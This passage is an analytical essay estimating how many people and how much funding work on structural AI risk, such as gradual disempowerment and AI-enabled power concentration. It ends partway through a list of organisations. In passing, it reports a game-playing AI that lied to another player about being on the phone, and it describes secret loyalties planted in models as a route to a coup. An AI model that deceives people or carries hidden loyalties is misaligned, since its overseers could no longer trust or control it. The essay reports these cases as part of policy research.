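# How Neglected Is Structural Risk from AI? Estimates of People, Money and Publications

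## What is structural risk from AI, and what does it mean to call it neglected?

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is risk that arises from how AI changes incentives, institutions and the balance of power, without any one actor or system being clearly at fault. A company may replace its staff with software because its rivals have done so, without intending harm, and the software may work as designed. Many such decisions together could still cause harm. The best-known example is gradual disempowerment, the slow and possibly permanent loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation in them.

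People who write about these risks often call them neglected. Charities and funders choosing between problems use the word in a fairly technical sense, to mean that few resources already go to a problem, and they treat this as a guide to how much a small increase would achieve. Whether structural risk is neglected in this sense depends on what counts as structural risk and on a usually unstated assumption about diminishing returns.

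### Accidents, misuse and structure

The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced the idea of structural risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI* to correct the way most analysts at the time sorted AI risks, as either accidents or misuse. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that crashes because it misreads its surroundings. Misuse is harm that people do on purpose, such as using deepfakes (realistic but synthetic photos, video or audio) for phishing or political smears.

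Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structure as a further category of risk, and their main example is nuclear deterrence. A state can feel fairly safe from a first strike as long as it knows that enough of its missiles and submarines would survive to hit back. AI that sifts surveillance data well enough to track those submarines would weaken that assurance, and a government that fears losing its weapons has a reason to use them early in a crisis. This could happen without any AI system malfunctioning or anyone misusing one, and the war itself might involve no AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this scenario is. They offered a historical parallel from 1914, which historians also dispute, in which the trains ran as intended but their interlocking timetables forced European governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise.

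The structural view differs from the other two in the remedy it suggests. Someone worried about misuse tries to change a malicious person's motives or access, and someone worried about accidents wants a more careful engineer. When the risk is structural, replacing any one person would leave it about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

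Existing pressures can also shape the design of AI. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for an emergency stop. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Because an accident like this one can have structural causes, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structure as a perspective that one can take on any risk, rather than as a fixed list of risks. This makes it hard to count the people working on structural risk.

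A count also needs comparisons, which usually come from three neighbouring fields. Technical alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Todd explains in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that this is difficult because developers cannot write good behaviour directly into a modern system. They can only watch what it does and adjust its internal numbers, so it may learn to pursue something they never wanted. Work on misuse tries to prevent people from deliberately causing harm with AI, for example by launching cyberattacks or getting help with making weapons. AI ethics is research on harms that AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. These fields partly overlap with structural risk. For example, Zwetsloot and Dafoe listed eroding privacy, displaced workers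 and monopolistic markets among the harms that can have structural causes, and privacy is also a common topic in AI ethics.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) gives the most developed account of structural risk from AI. It examines how humanity could lose control of its civilisation even if no AI system ever plotted to take control.

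Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures broadly produce what people want, despite wars, pollution and trafficking. This is partly because people control these systems deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. It is also because the systems cannot run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think the importance of this dependence is underestimated because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

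The economy depends on people as both consumers and workers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of output, and labour's share of output has stayed near 60% for more than a century. Most people have money because firms need their work, and their spending gives firms a reason to make what they want. States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need pushed governments towards public schooling and wider political rights, and that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services. Dependence on people also constrains culture, though more loosely, because beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear along with those communities.

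The next step in the argument is that AI removes the need for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into others; someone using a calculator still has to know which sums to do. AI could become a better substitute for people in nearly all thinking work, including deciding what to do next. Wages would then stop being households' main source of income, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little material reason to keep its citizens represented. Where a system already rewards something bad for people, such as addictive media, AI would produce it more efficiently than human staff do.

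*Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes how this outcome could come about without anyone wanting it. In its scenario, a financial firm adopts AI trading systems and beats its rivals, who then adopt them too. Some years later, a corporate board overrules its AI advisers, and the share price falls because the advisers had the better strategy. By the time anyone notices that the AI systems are advancing poor proxies for human welfare, the people nominally in charge may no longer understand the systems well enough to change course.

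Kulveit and colleagues argue that failures spread from one part of society to another, so voters, for example, may not be able to fix an economic failure by taxing AI profits and sharing out the proceeds. Companies that gain from replacing workers can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which leads to rules that let them replace more workers. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two end points. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but have less and less influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy or food because the economy puts these to other uses, and Kulveit and colleagues think human extinction could plausibly follow.

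This argument reasons from mechanisms and depends mostly on the claim that AI will replace human thinking almost everywhere. If people keep doing a large share of the work that institutions need, institutions will still depend on them to some extent. The labour-share figures cannot settle the matter because they describe the world before the change. Early wage data might not settle it either, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise as automation proceeds and collapse only shortly before it is complete. 80,000 Hours, which is sympathetic to the argument, also lists several reasons to doubt its last steps, including that capable AI might help people manage the transition, that systems which are not scheming may be unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, and that a future run largely by AI might not be bad. It says it is very uncertain how likely any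 of these scenarios are.

If the argument holds, though, success in technical alignment would not remove the danger. Each system could do what its owner asked while humanity as a whole lost control of events. Kulveit and colleagues say so explicitly, and add that no one has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing it. That is the reason to count structural work separately instead of assuming that general AI safety funding covers it.

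### The arithmetic of neglectedness

The usual way to turn such a count into a judgement about priorities is the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, first created it. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives a quantitative version, with slightly different names for the factors:

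- **Importance** = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- **Tractability** = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- **Neglectedness** = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiply the three and the middle terms cancel:

(good done ÷ ~~% solved~~) × (~~% solved~~ ÷ ~~% increase~~) × (~~% increase~~ ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

Suppose a problem now receives $20 million, and a 10% increase in resources would solve 1% of it. Suppose too that solving that 1% would do 1,000 units of good, by whatever measure one chooses. The increase would cost $2 million, or $2,000 for each unit of good.

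The cancelling is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any problem. *Against neglectedness* objects that one could insert any quantity into the middle of the chain and get the same answer. Oesterheld (2017) argues in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* that the product is the expected value under idealised definitions, but that people rarely apply the factors that way. They usually look up how much money a problem gets and infer that less money means more good per dollar. That inference needs a further premise about how returns diminish.

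The common premise is that returns are logarithmic. Let R be the resources already spent on a problem and B the total benefit so far. Then

B = k × ln(R)

where k is a constant that reflects how important and how tractable the problem is. The value of one more dollar is the slope of this curve:

dB/dR = k ÷ R

So the value of the marginal dollar is inversely proportional to R, the amount others have already spent. The same result follows without calculus, because on a logarithmic curve every doubling of resources brings the same benefit, k × ln(2). Doubling costs R dollars, so the average benefit per dollar is k × ln(2) / R, which falls as R grows.

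Suppose two problems are equally important and tractable, but $20 million has already been spent on one and $400 million on the other. A marginal dollar yields k/20,000,000 on the first and k/400,000,000 on the second, a ratio of 20 to 1. This ratio applies only to small additions. A $20 million grant would double the first budget but raise the second by only 5%, and on the same curve it would do about 14 times as much good on the first problem. A donor with enough money would keep giving to the smaller field until its total also reached $400 million and its advantage disappeared.

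Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, derives a logarithmic curve by modelling a research field as a large collection of separate problems. He assumes that their difficulties range over several orders of magnitude, with roughly as many problems at each order, and that the hard ones are on average no more valuable than the easy ones. Researchers who start with the easiest must then put in about ten times as much effort to solve the problems at each successive order of magnitude, for about the same benefit each time. When he varied the order in which researchers pick their problems, the curve changed somewhat but kept its general shape. In one example with 100 problems, raising total effort from 200 units to 1,000 cut the marginal return to about a quarter of its earlier value, compared with a fifth under an exact logarithmic curve.

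There is some evidence beyond the model. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, finds support for the pattern in drug approvals, industrial experience curves and the history of research progress. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives the example of childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa, where expanding coverage in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in today's money. Large funders have since funded those opportunities, and the cheapest global health programmes now cost about $3,000 per life saved. Diminishing returns seem well supported, but the exact curve is much less certain, and the 20-to-1 figure is sensitive to it. If the value of a marginal dollar fell with the square root of past spending, the ratio in the example would be about 4.5 to 1.

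80,000 Hours is cautious about gaps of this size. It scores each factor on a scale where two points mean a tenfold difference, and it treats a total difference of three points or less as a close call. A 20-to-1 gap in spending is 2.6 points, which on its own falls within that range.

### When the rule fails

The logarithmic curve is least reliable when a field is new, as Cotton-Barratt says. The formula breaks down completely if nobody has spent anything on a problem, because any contribution is then an infinite percentage increase.

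A very small field may also need a minimum size before it achieves much. Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, reached this view by looking at animal welfare problems that almost no one works on, such as the treatment of baitfish. The first people to work on such a problem have no earlier research to build on and no experienced colleagues to learn from, and they must persuade donors to care about something the donors have never heard of. Until this groundwork is done, each new researcher may add more than the one before. 80,000 Hours allows for this in fields of fewer than about 100 people, though it expects diminishing returns to be normal for broad areas. A commenter on Šimčikas's post replied that the framework already covers this case, since a problem where a little money achieves nothing scores low on tractability. That is correct, but it means that someone who looks only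 at neglectedness will be misled. It also means that the size of the planned contribution matters, because one grant large enough to get a field through its groundwork could be worth making where ten small ones would not.

*Against neglectedness* raises a different difficulty, which applies when work brings benefits only once it is finished, as in eradicating a disease. Early and late contributions are then equally necessary, so a newcomer can infer little about the value of joining from the fact that earlier workers took the easy parts.

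The rule also misleads when resources will arrive later anyway. For a problem with a one-off solution, the relevant figure is total spending over the life of the effort, including future spending. Suppose other funders will put a further $380 million into the smaller of the two hypothetical problems before the solution is due. On the logarithmic curve, an extra dollar now adds to an eventual total of $400 million, so it loses its advantage over a dollar for the larger problem, except for any benefit of acting early. For this reason, *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024), which describes how Open Philanthropy chose its causes, defines neglectedness by both the attention a problem receives now and the attention it is likely to receive later if the funder stays out. Donny Feng treats this as a separate justification for the heuristic, because money in an area that others will keep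 ignoring is less likely to duplicate theirs. For a young field that is growing fast, this year's budget can therefore overstate neglect considerably.

### Three claims in one word

*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* notes that people use "neglected" to mean different things, sometimes that a problem gets few resources and sometimes that it gets fewer than it should. When people call structural risk from AI neglected, they tend to conflate three claims.

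The simplest meaning of "neglected" is that few resources go to the problem in absolute terms. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems* puts the number of people working on many AI risks other than alignment and control "in the tens". Those resources are the R in the formula, and a head count can test the claim directly.

A second claim is that structural risk gets few resources relative to other AI risks. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control, which would make those fields many times larger than structural risk work. The comparison is evidence about the value of an extra dollar only if the problems are similar in importance and tractability. If the $400 million problem in the example were 20 times as important as the other, an extra dollar would do equal good on both. Relative claims can also mislead about absolute size, since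 a field might be small compared with technical alignment and still have all the people it can usefully employ.

People may also call a problem neglected because it gets few resources relative to its size. Oehlsen's figures from global health show that this measure can rank problems very differently from the absolute amount spent. In a chart she reproduces, philanthropic and aid spending on suicide by pesticide poisoning is under $5 million a year, for about 100,000 deaths. Spending on harm from alcohol is $5–10 million, for about 2.4 million deaths. Alcohol has the larger budget but receives only about $2–4 per death, compared with nearly $50 for pesticide suicide if spending on it is near the upper bound. Oehlsen uses the same kind of ratio to single out lead poisoning, which accounts for about 1% of the global burden of disease but receives less than 0.01% of philanthropic money.

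Global health researchers can calculate such ratios because they have decades of data on deaths and illness, but nobody has comparable data on gradual disempowerment. Anyone who calls it neglected relative to its size has to judge how likely and how bad it would be, and two people's estimates of that can differ by a factor of a hundred even if they agree on every budget figure.

The ratio is also misleading if its estimates of harm and effort cover different problems. 80,000 Hours warns that importance and neglectedness must refer to the same problem, and that a narrowly defined problem tends to look more pressing than a broad one. It usually counts only direct effort, from people consciously working on the problem, and allows for indirect help from neighbouring fields when it scores tractability. An estimate for structural risk could easily divide the harm from everything AI might do to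 work, politics and culture by the small number of researchers who use the phrase "gradual disempowerment". A fair ratio would either include only the harm those researchers study or also count the economists, political scientists and others who work on the rest.

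## Which research counts as structural-risk research?

Whether a paper, grant or researcher counts towards structural risk depends on the definition used. An economist who measures how chatbots affect translators' wages may never have heard of gradual disempowerment, but the results bear directly on it. An engineer who tests AI models for hidden loyalties may want to prevent a coup or just to sell a secure product, and would use much the same methods either way. The field looks large if people like these are included and very small if they are not.

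Whether research counts as structural-risk research could depend on the cause of the harm, the outcome that people fear, the author's stated motive or the remedy that the work proposes. All four criteria are reasonable, but they give different results in many cases.

### Cause, outcome, motive and intervention

Under the cause test, a risk is structural if no single actor is at fault. Zwetsloot and Dafoe apply the test only to people, counting a risk as structural if replacing any one of them would leave it about the same. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, extends the test to AI systems. It defines structural risks as harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls,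 would not have prevented.

But most harms have several causes. Researchers may publish a language model because their careers reward publication, and someone else may then use it to spread misinformation. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* gives this as an example of misuse that also has structural causes. Replying to a comment on the post, its author doubted that the categories were worth having, because malice, incompetence and incentives often combine to cause harm and it is unclear what it would mean for one of them to be "mostly" responsible. If the cause test includes every harm in which incentives played a part, it includes a great deal of research on misuse and accidents.

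A strict version of the test leaves out too much. Rohin Shah, later first author of the Google DeepMind paper, commented on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that calling a harm structural suggests nobody in particular did wrong. But the Uber engineers who disabled the emergency brake arguably did wrong, and they were also responding to pressure. Another commenter noted that the law recognises several grades between intent and pure accident, including recklessness and negligence. A company that skips a safety test to keep up with a rival could be reckless and still be acting on incentives that any company in its place would face.

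The outcome test counts research as structural-risk research if the harm it studies is a loss of human influence. This fits gradual disempowerment but not the nuclear deterrence example, where the feared outcome is a war. The test also includes much of technical alignment, because an AI system that seized control would end human influence too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, distinguish active from passive loss of control. In the passive kind, people lose control by relying too heavily on AI that society has widely adopted. This distinction depends on the cause of the loss, so the outcome test alone cannot separate the two kinds.

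The motive test counts people who say they are trying to reduce the risk. 80,000 Hours roughly applies this test by counting only direct effort, which greatly changes the result. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, many people in government, law, academia and civil society work on concentrated power in general, but very few of them work on the kind AI might cause.

A funder that uses the motive test can also change how many researchers pass it. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, asked for projects that focus tightly on power concentration through AI rather than "adjacent issues like AI safety or existing inequalities". It also accepted defences that were not specific to AI, and noted that most of its twelve priority areas already had active research communities. A legal scholar who studies oversight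 of intelligence agencies could therefore join the field by explaining how the work bears on AI, with little change to the work itself. The test would still exclude the economist who studies translators' wages and has no interest in AI safety, whatever the results show.

The intervention test classifies research by what it would change. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought structural risks call for shared norms and institutions, and for more social scientists and historians in AI policy. Kulveit and colleagues list four kinds of response: measuring disempowerment, limiting how much influence AI accumulates, strengthening human control, and aligning whole social systems.

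Remedies are easier to identify than causes or motives, but many of them serve several purposes. 80,000 Hours recommends alignment audits and better internal security at AI companies to stop people from training AI to advance their own interests, but both are also standard precautions against misaligned systems and theft. Shah and colleagues note that methods for aligning a model to any chosen target would help governments regulate models. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025), however, argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and ends by calling for good governance. The intervention test might include this paper because of its last few pages, but it would miss most research that only measures or explains something, because such research proposes no remedy.

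### Three counts and twelve examples

No single test works, so it helps to count in three ways and compare the results. The counts below are meant for that comparison, and researchers in the field do not use them.

- **Narrow count** = work that names structural AI risk or gradual disempowerment as its subject
- **Middle count** = the narrow count plus work on power concentration, competitive pressure between AI developers or users, and interacting AI agents
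- **Broad count** = the middle count plus any research on how AI affects work, politics, culture or institutions

All three counts classify research by subject, which a reader can usually identify from the title and abstract without guessing at motives. The narrow count gives results close to those of the motive test, and it misses people who do the same work under another name. The middle count adds research on the main ways structural harm could occur. The broad count also includes research that isn't about danger, so a study that finds AI has no effect on employment is counted along with one that finds mass unemployment. Much of this research comes from older disciplines such as economics and political science.

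Twelve real examples show where the boundaries fall. Three are studies that Bengio and colleagues review. The first found that four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on an online labour platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. The second found that clinicians who had used AI-assisted diagnosis for three months were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. The third found that people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their opinions towards those it suggested. A study of how recommendation algorithms affect political views would be classified the same way as the third.

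Two examples involve several agents. Shah and colleagues mention Critch and Krueger's 2020 work on "multi-multi alignment", the problem of making many AI systems serve many people, and say that most such failures would be structural risks by their own definition. Bengio and colleagues describe a game-playing AI that ignored another player's message and then falsely claimed to have been on the phone with its girlfriend. The game had several players, but they use the case as evidence about one system's ability to deceive.

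Three more examples concern power. *New 80k problem profile*, a post by the author of the 80,000 Hours profile, names *AI-enabled coups* as among the best work on the subject so far. Longview Philanthropy asked for projects on the other two, which are methods for detecting secret loyalties in AI models and how the computing power behind advanced AI is spread across democracies.

| Example | Narrow | Middle | Broad | Reason |
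|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues on gradual disempowerment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gradual disempowerment is its subject |
| *AI-enabled coups* | No | Yes | Yes | Power concentration, by deliberate seizure |
| Detecting secret loyalties | No | Yes | Yes | Power concentration; without that purpose, it would be security or alignment work |
| Computing power across democracies | No | Yes | Yes | Power concentration between countries |
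| Critch and Krueger on multi-multi alignment | No | Yes | Yes | Interacting AI agents |
| Bengio and colleagues on competition between AI developers | No | Yes | Yes | Competitive pressure to cut back on safety |
| Freelance writers' jobs and earnings | No | No | Yes | Effect of AI on work |
| Clinicians' skill at detecting tumours | No | No | Yes | Effect of AI on work |
| Chatbots and writers' opinions | No | No | Yes | Effect of AI on culture and politics |
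| Deception by a game-playing AI | No | No | No | One system's capabilities |
| Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung on misalignment and misuse | No | No | No | Governance appears only as a closing recommendation |
| Shah and colleagues on Google DeepMind's safety strategy | No | No | No | Defines structural risks but does not study them |

The narrow count includes one of the twelve examples, the middle count six and the broad count nine. The definition alone can therefore make a count several times larger or smaller. The proportions don't indicate the size of the field, because the examples were chosen to show where the boundaries lie.

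The table also shows why a keyword search would miscount papers. The abstract of the Google DeepMind paper contains "structural risks", so a search would wrongly include the paper in the narrow count. The subtitle of *Gradual Disempowerment* instead refers to "systemic existential risks".

The computing-power example would be classified differently if its purpose changed. The European Union presumes, under Article 51 of the AI Act, that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). This rule also uses computing power, but it does so to identify powerful models for safety duties and has little to do with who controls them. A paper about how well the threshold works would therefore fall outside the middle count.

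Careful readers would disagree about whether to count some papers. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises the dominant approaches to AI safety and favours the methods of system safety, an older engineering discipline. One reader might leave it out of the broad count because it is about how researchers think, while another might include it because research communities are institutions. Statistical methods can correct for inconsistent use of a definition, but they can't determine which definition to use.

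### The deliberate seizure of power

Coups are the hardest case to classify. Extreme power concentration means that a small group gains lasting, unchecked power over everyone else with the help of AI, whether by plan or by drift. 80,000 Hours describes three routes that could combine. People might use AI to seize control of existing institutions, which is the only route that necessarily involves a plot. Economic forces might make a few actors so rich that they could sway or bypass governments. Or most people might lose the ability to understand what is happening and to act together, which 80,000 Hours calls epistemic interference.

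80,000 Hours describes several ways a military coup could work. Developers might train military AI systems to obey a head of state instead of the law. Someone inside an AI company might give its models a secret loyalty, which could be passed on to later generations of models, including ones that armed forces eventually use. Or a state or company with a large lead in hacking might take over many military systems at once. Someone is to blame in each case, so on the cause test they look like misuse.

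The opportunity for a coup, however, does not depend on any particular plotter. Longview Philanthropy points out that people who wanted to centralise power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials, judges and employees, any of whom might refuse. Large undertakings also took many people. According to 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. If AI did most of these jobs, this protection would disappear, whoever was in charge, and stopping one plotter would leave the next with the same means. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same loss of dependence on people, but here someone takes advantage of it.

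Sorting research by Google DeepMind's risk categories would leave a large part of the work on coups with no obvious place. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user causing harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment as an AI system knowingly doing so. Suppose the head of an AI company builds a model to help seize power, and the company's intent is whatever its head wants. The model then does what its developer intended, so this is neither misuse nor misalignment under those definitions. It is also not clearly structural, because replacing one person might have prevented it. This gap is not an error, since Shah and colleagues say that their categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

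People who study power concentration also disagree about its boundaries. *New 80k problem profile* reports that some worry mainly about people who deliberately seek power, and others about economic forces. Some treat takeover by people and takeover by AI as different risks, while others see both as forms of power concentration. On the second view, research on AI takeover would count as work on power concentration, and a comparison between structural risk and technical alignment would count much of the same research on both sides. The post also notes that the best time to prevent a seizure of power might be early, when it would still look like a gradual erosion of checks and balances.

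The middle count includes research on seizures of power because structural conditions create the opportunity for them, even when the seizure itself is misuse. The narrow count includes this research only if it also names structural risk or gradual disempowerment as its subject. Including it could raise the middle count considerably. Listing it separately would let readers who regard it as misuse subtract it, but grant titles may not always give enough detail to do this. For example, a single call for proposals from Longview Philanthropy covers secret loyalties and the misuse of autonomous weapons, but also falling wages and governments that come to depend on AI for their revenue.

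### Where official and laboratory taxonomies put structural risk

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They define systemic risks as those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. The report has no category called structural risk. Systemic risk comes close, but its definition does not depend on incentives or fault. For example, it includes loneliness among heavy users of AI companion apps, whether or not competition between companies contributes to that loneliness.

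The contents of the category have also changed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) listed six kinds of systemic risk: labour-market risks, a global divide in AI research, market concentration, environmental risks, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition has a narrower scope, covering only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and lists just two: labour-market impacts and risks to human autonomy. Market concentration no longer has its own section. An Indian government minister writes in a foreword that the edition reviews concentration of power, but the table of contents has no section on that either.

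In the same table of contents, malicious use takes up 26 pages, malfunctions 13 and systemic risks 12. Counting everything under systemic risks as structural risk would give it nearly a quarter of the chapter on risks, but gradual disempowerment gets much less. The section on loss of control deals with active loss of control, and according to a footnote, the section on autonomy partly covers scenarios similar to passive loss of control. In the autonomy section, Bengio and colleagues mention that losses of individual autonomy might build up across economic, political and social systems until they cross some threshold, but they call this highly speculative. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, were in the report's writing group, so at least some of its members knew of the argument.

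"Systemic risk" has a different meaning in European law, as Bengio and colleagues warn in a footnote. The AI Act defines it as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant effect on the European market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition starts from what the most capable models can do rather than from the situation in which people use them, as a structural account would.

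The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which tells companies how they can meet their duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI), is more specific. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Most of the risks on this list are forms of misuse, and the Code defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a single model. A society that handed more and more decisions to models it could still switch off would not meet that definition. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's long list of examples includes concentration of power, along with privacy, the environment and animal welfare.

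According to the Code, systemic risks may appear quickly, and a small number of actors may be able to set them off. These features fit a coup better than gradual disempowerment, which is slow and involves almost everyone. Gradual disempowerment does fit two other features that the Code associates with systemic risk, since it could set off chain reactions and be very hard to reverse. None of these features is a strict requirement, so a company could assess gradual disempowerment as a systemic risk, but the Code does not specifically call for this.

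In a Google DeepMind paper, Shah and colleagues list "structural risks" alongside misuse, misalignment and mistakes as one of four areas of risk, and name incentives and culture among their drivers. They leave structural risks out of scope, arguing that the category is much bigger than the others, that each risk in it often needs its own approach, and that an AI developer can do little about problems that require new norms or institutions. Allan Dafoe, who introduced the idea of structural risk with Zwetsloot six years earlier, co-wrote the paper. The exclusion is reasonable for a paper about technical methods, and it is weak evidence about how much structural work the company does elsewhere.

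### How categories distort a count

If someone sorted the twelve examples in the table using only the two areas that Google DeepMind's strategy covers, misuse and misalignment, none would count as structural-risk research, even though half of them belong in the middle count. The work on coups and secret loyalties would go under misuse. Critch and Krueger's work and the game-playing AI would probably go under misalignment, and two papers would go under both. The other six would fit neither area: gradual disempowerment, competition between developers, computing power across democracies and the three studies of AI's social effects.

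The same thing can happen even in a taxonomy that has a suitable category. Bengio and colleagues explain that a company that spends heavily on safety may lose ground to faster rivals, a standard example of structural pressure. They discuss this under market failures, in the chapter on managing risks, so a count of the risks in their report would miss it. Inventories such as the MIT AI Risk Repository and counts of conference papers also depend on their categories. A zero in any of them could mean that nobody does the work or that it is listed under another heading.

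Vague categories usually make the count too large. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) followed the European definition of systemic risk and narrowed 1,781 documents to 86 papers, in which it found 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of it. Even with one definition, a count taken before screening would have been about 20 times the size of the final set. The 86 papers are not a count of structural-risk research either, because the European term covers so much else. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), which surveyed experts, divided the risks mentioned in the AI Act into four groups: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety such as weapons, and harmful bias. Weapons are mainly a matter of misuse, and bias is a central topic in AI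 ethics.

A vague category can also make a field look more neglected than it is. *What we're missing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that structural risks deserve more attention alongside misalignment and misuse, partly because advanced AI will probably cause upheaval that creates structural risks no one has foreseen. That may well be true, but nobody can list the people working on a risk that no one has identified. An estimate that included unforeseen risks would therefore define the harm more broadly than the effort, which is the mismatch 80,000 Hours warns against.

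## How many people work on structural risk?

Published estimates of how many people work on structural risk from AI range from about five full-time researchers to a few dozen people. They cover different parts of the problem, some include part-timers, and none exactly matches the narrow, middle or broad count. The usual estimate for technical AI safety is about 600 people, which is also uncertain. Any claim that structural risk is neglected relative to technical AI safety depends on both estimates.

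### The size of AI safety as a whole

For comparison, McAleese (2025) estimated in a September 2025 LessWrong post, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, that 67 active organisations employed 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety. One FTE is one person working full time, or several part-timers whose hours add up to one full-time job. He counted another 500 FTEs at 49 organisations that work on policy, governance and advocacy. He searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then estimated the size of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its published work. He called each final figure an intuitive guess.

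80,000 Hours cites this analysis for its figure of about 1,000 people in alignment and control. But McAleese's total of 1,100 includes policy and advocacy staff, some of whom work on structural risk, so his figure of about 600 is the better comparison for technical alignment.

Readers of the post found mistakes in individual rows. Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, appeared twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs, and McAleese replaced the two rows with a single entry of 30. Others were surprised by the low figures of 40 for Anthropic and 30 for Google DeepMind. One commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he had counted only teams working full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. He accepted that this could miss many staff who work on safety some of the time.

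The table lists 10 FTEs at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there put the true number at about 18. The researcher also pointed out that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. The count omits academics who study the same problems without using the label, as well as a number of Chinese groups. McAleese agreed that he was using staff at these organisations as a proxy for the size of the field.

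The number of safety researchers at AI companies depends heavily on the definition. McAleese gives Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta a combined 90 technical FTEs. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey by Arb Research, puts the teams that adjust models' behaviour by repeatedly correcting their output at more than 500 people "in some sense". Much of that work also makes a product more useful, so how much of it counts as safety research is debatable. Olson (2026) gives a newspaper estimate closer to McAleese's in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, concluding from the companies' staffing that the people focused on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred.

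Another commenter noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years keep rising. In 2022 he estimated that fewer than 50 people had worked on technical safety in 2016, but in 2025 he estimated that more than 100 had. If each update adds people whom earlier counts missed, the latest count is probably missing people too. The commenter inferred that the true number is 50 to 100% higher than the current count, which would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs in 2025.

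Part of the rise, however, comes from a change of method. McAleese's earlier model assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily. His newer model uses each organisation's 2025 size for every year since it was founded, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers as early as 2010. This overstates the earliest years most. For 2022, his newer table adds up to 386 FTEs, 29% more than the 300 he estimated at the time, and part of that increase also comes from the new method. The revisions therefore suggest an undercount smaller than 50 to 100%, although the Center for Human-Compatible AI shows that the figure for a single organisation can be too low by that much.

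In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, written for 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2026) also thinks 1,100 may be too low because it leaves out organisations that don't describe their work as AI safety. She estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. Her estimate covers all the major risks together, so it can't be used as a count of people working on technical alignment.

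### Published estimates for structural risk

McAleese has no category for structural risk. He sorts technical organisations mostly by research topic but non-technical ones by activity, such as research or advocacy, so people who study power concentration could be under several headings. Five entries come closest:

- Formation Research, with 2 FTEs, is the only organisation under "lock-in risk research". Lock-in means that a harmful state of affairs becomes permanent.
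- ACS, the research group that led the work on *Gradual Disempowerment*, has 5 FTEs under "interdisciplinary".
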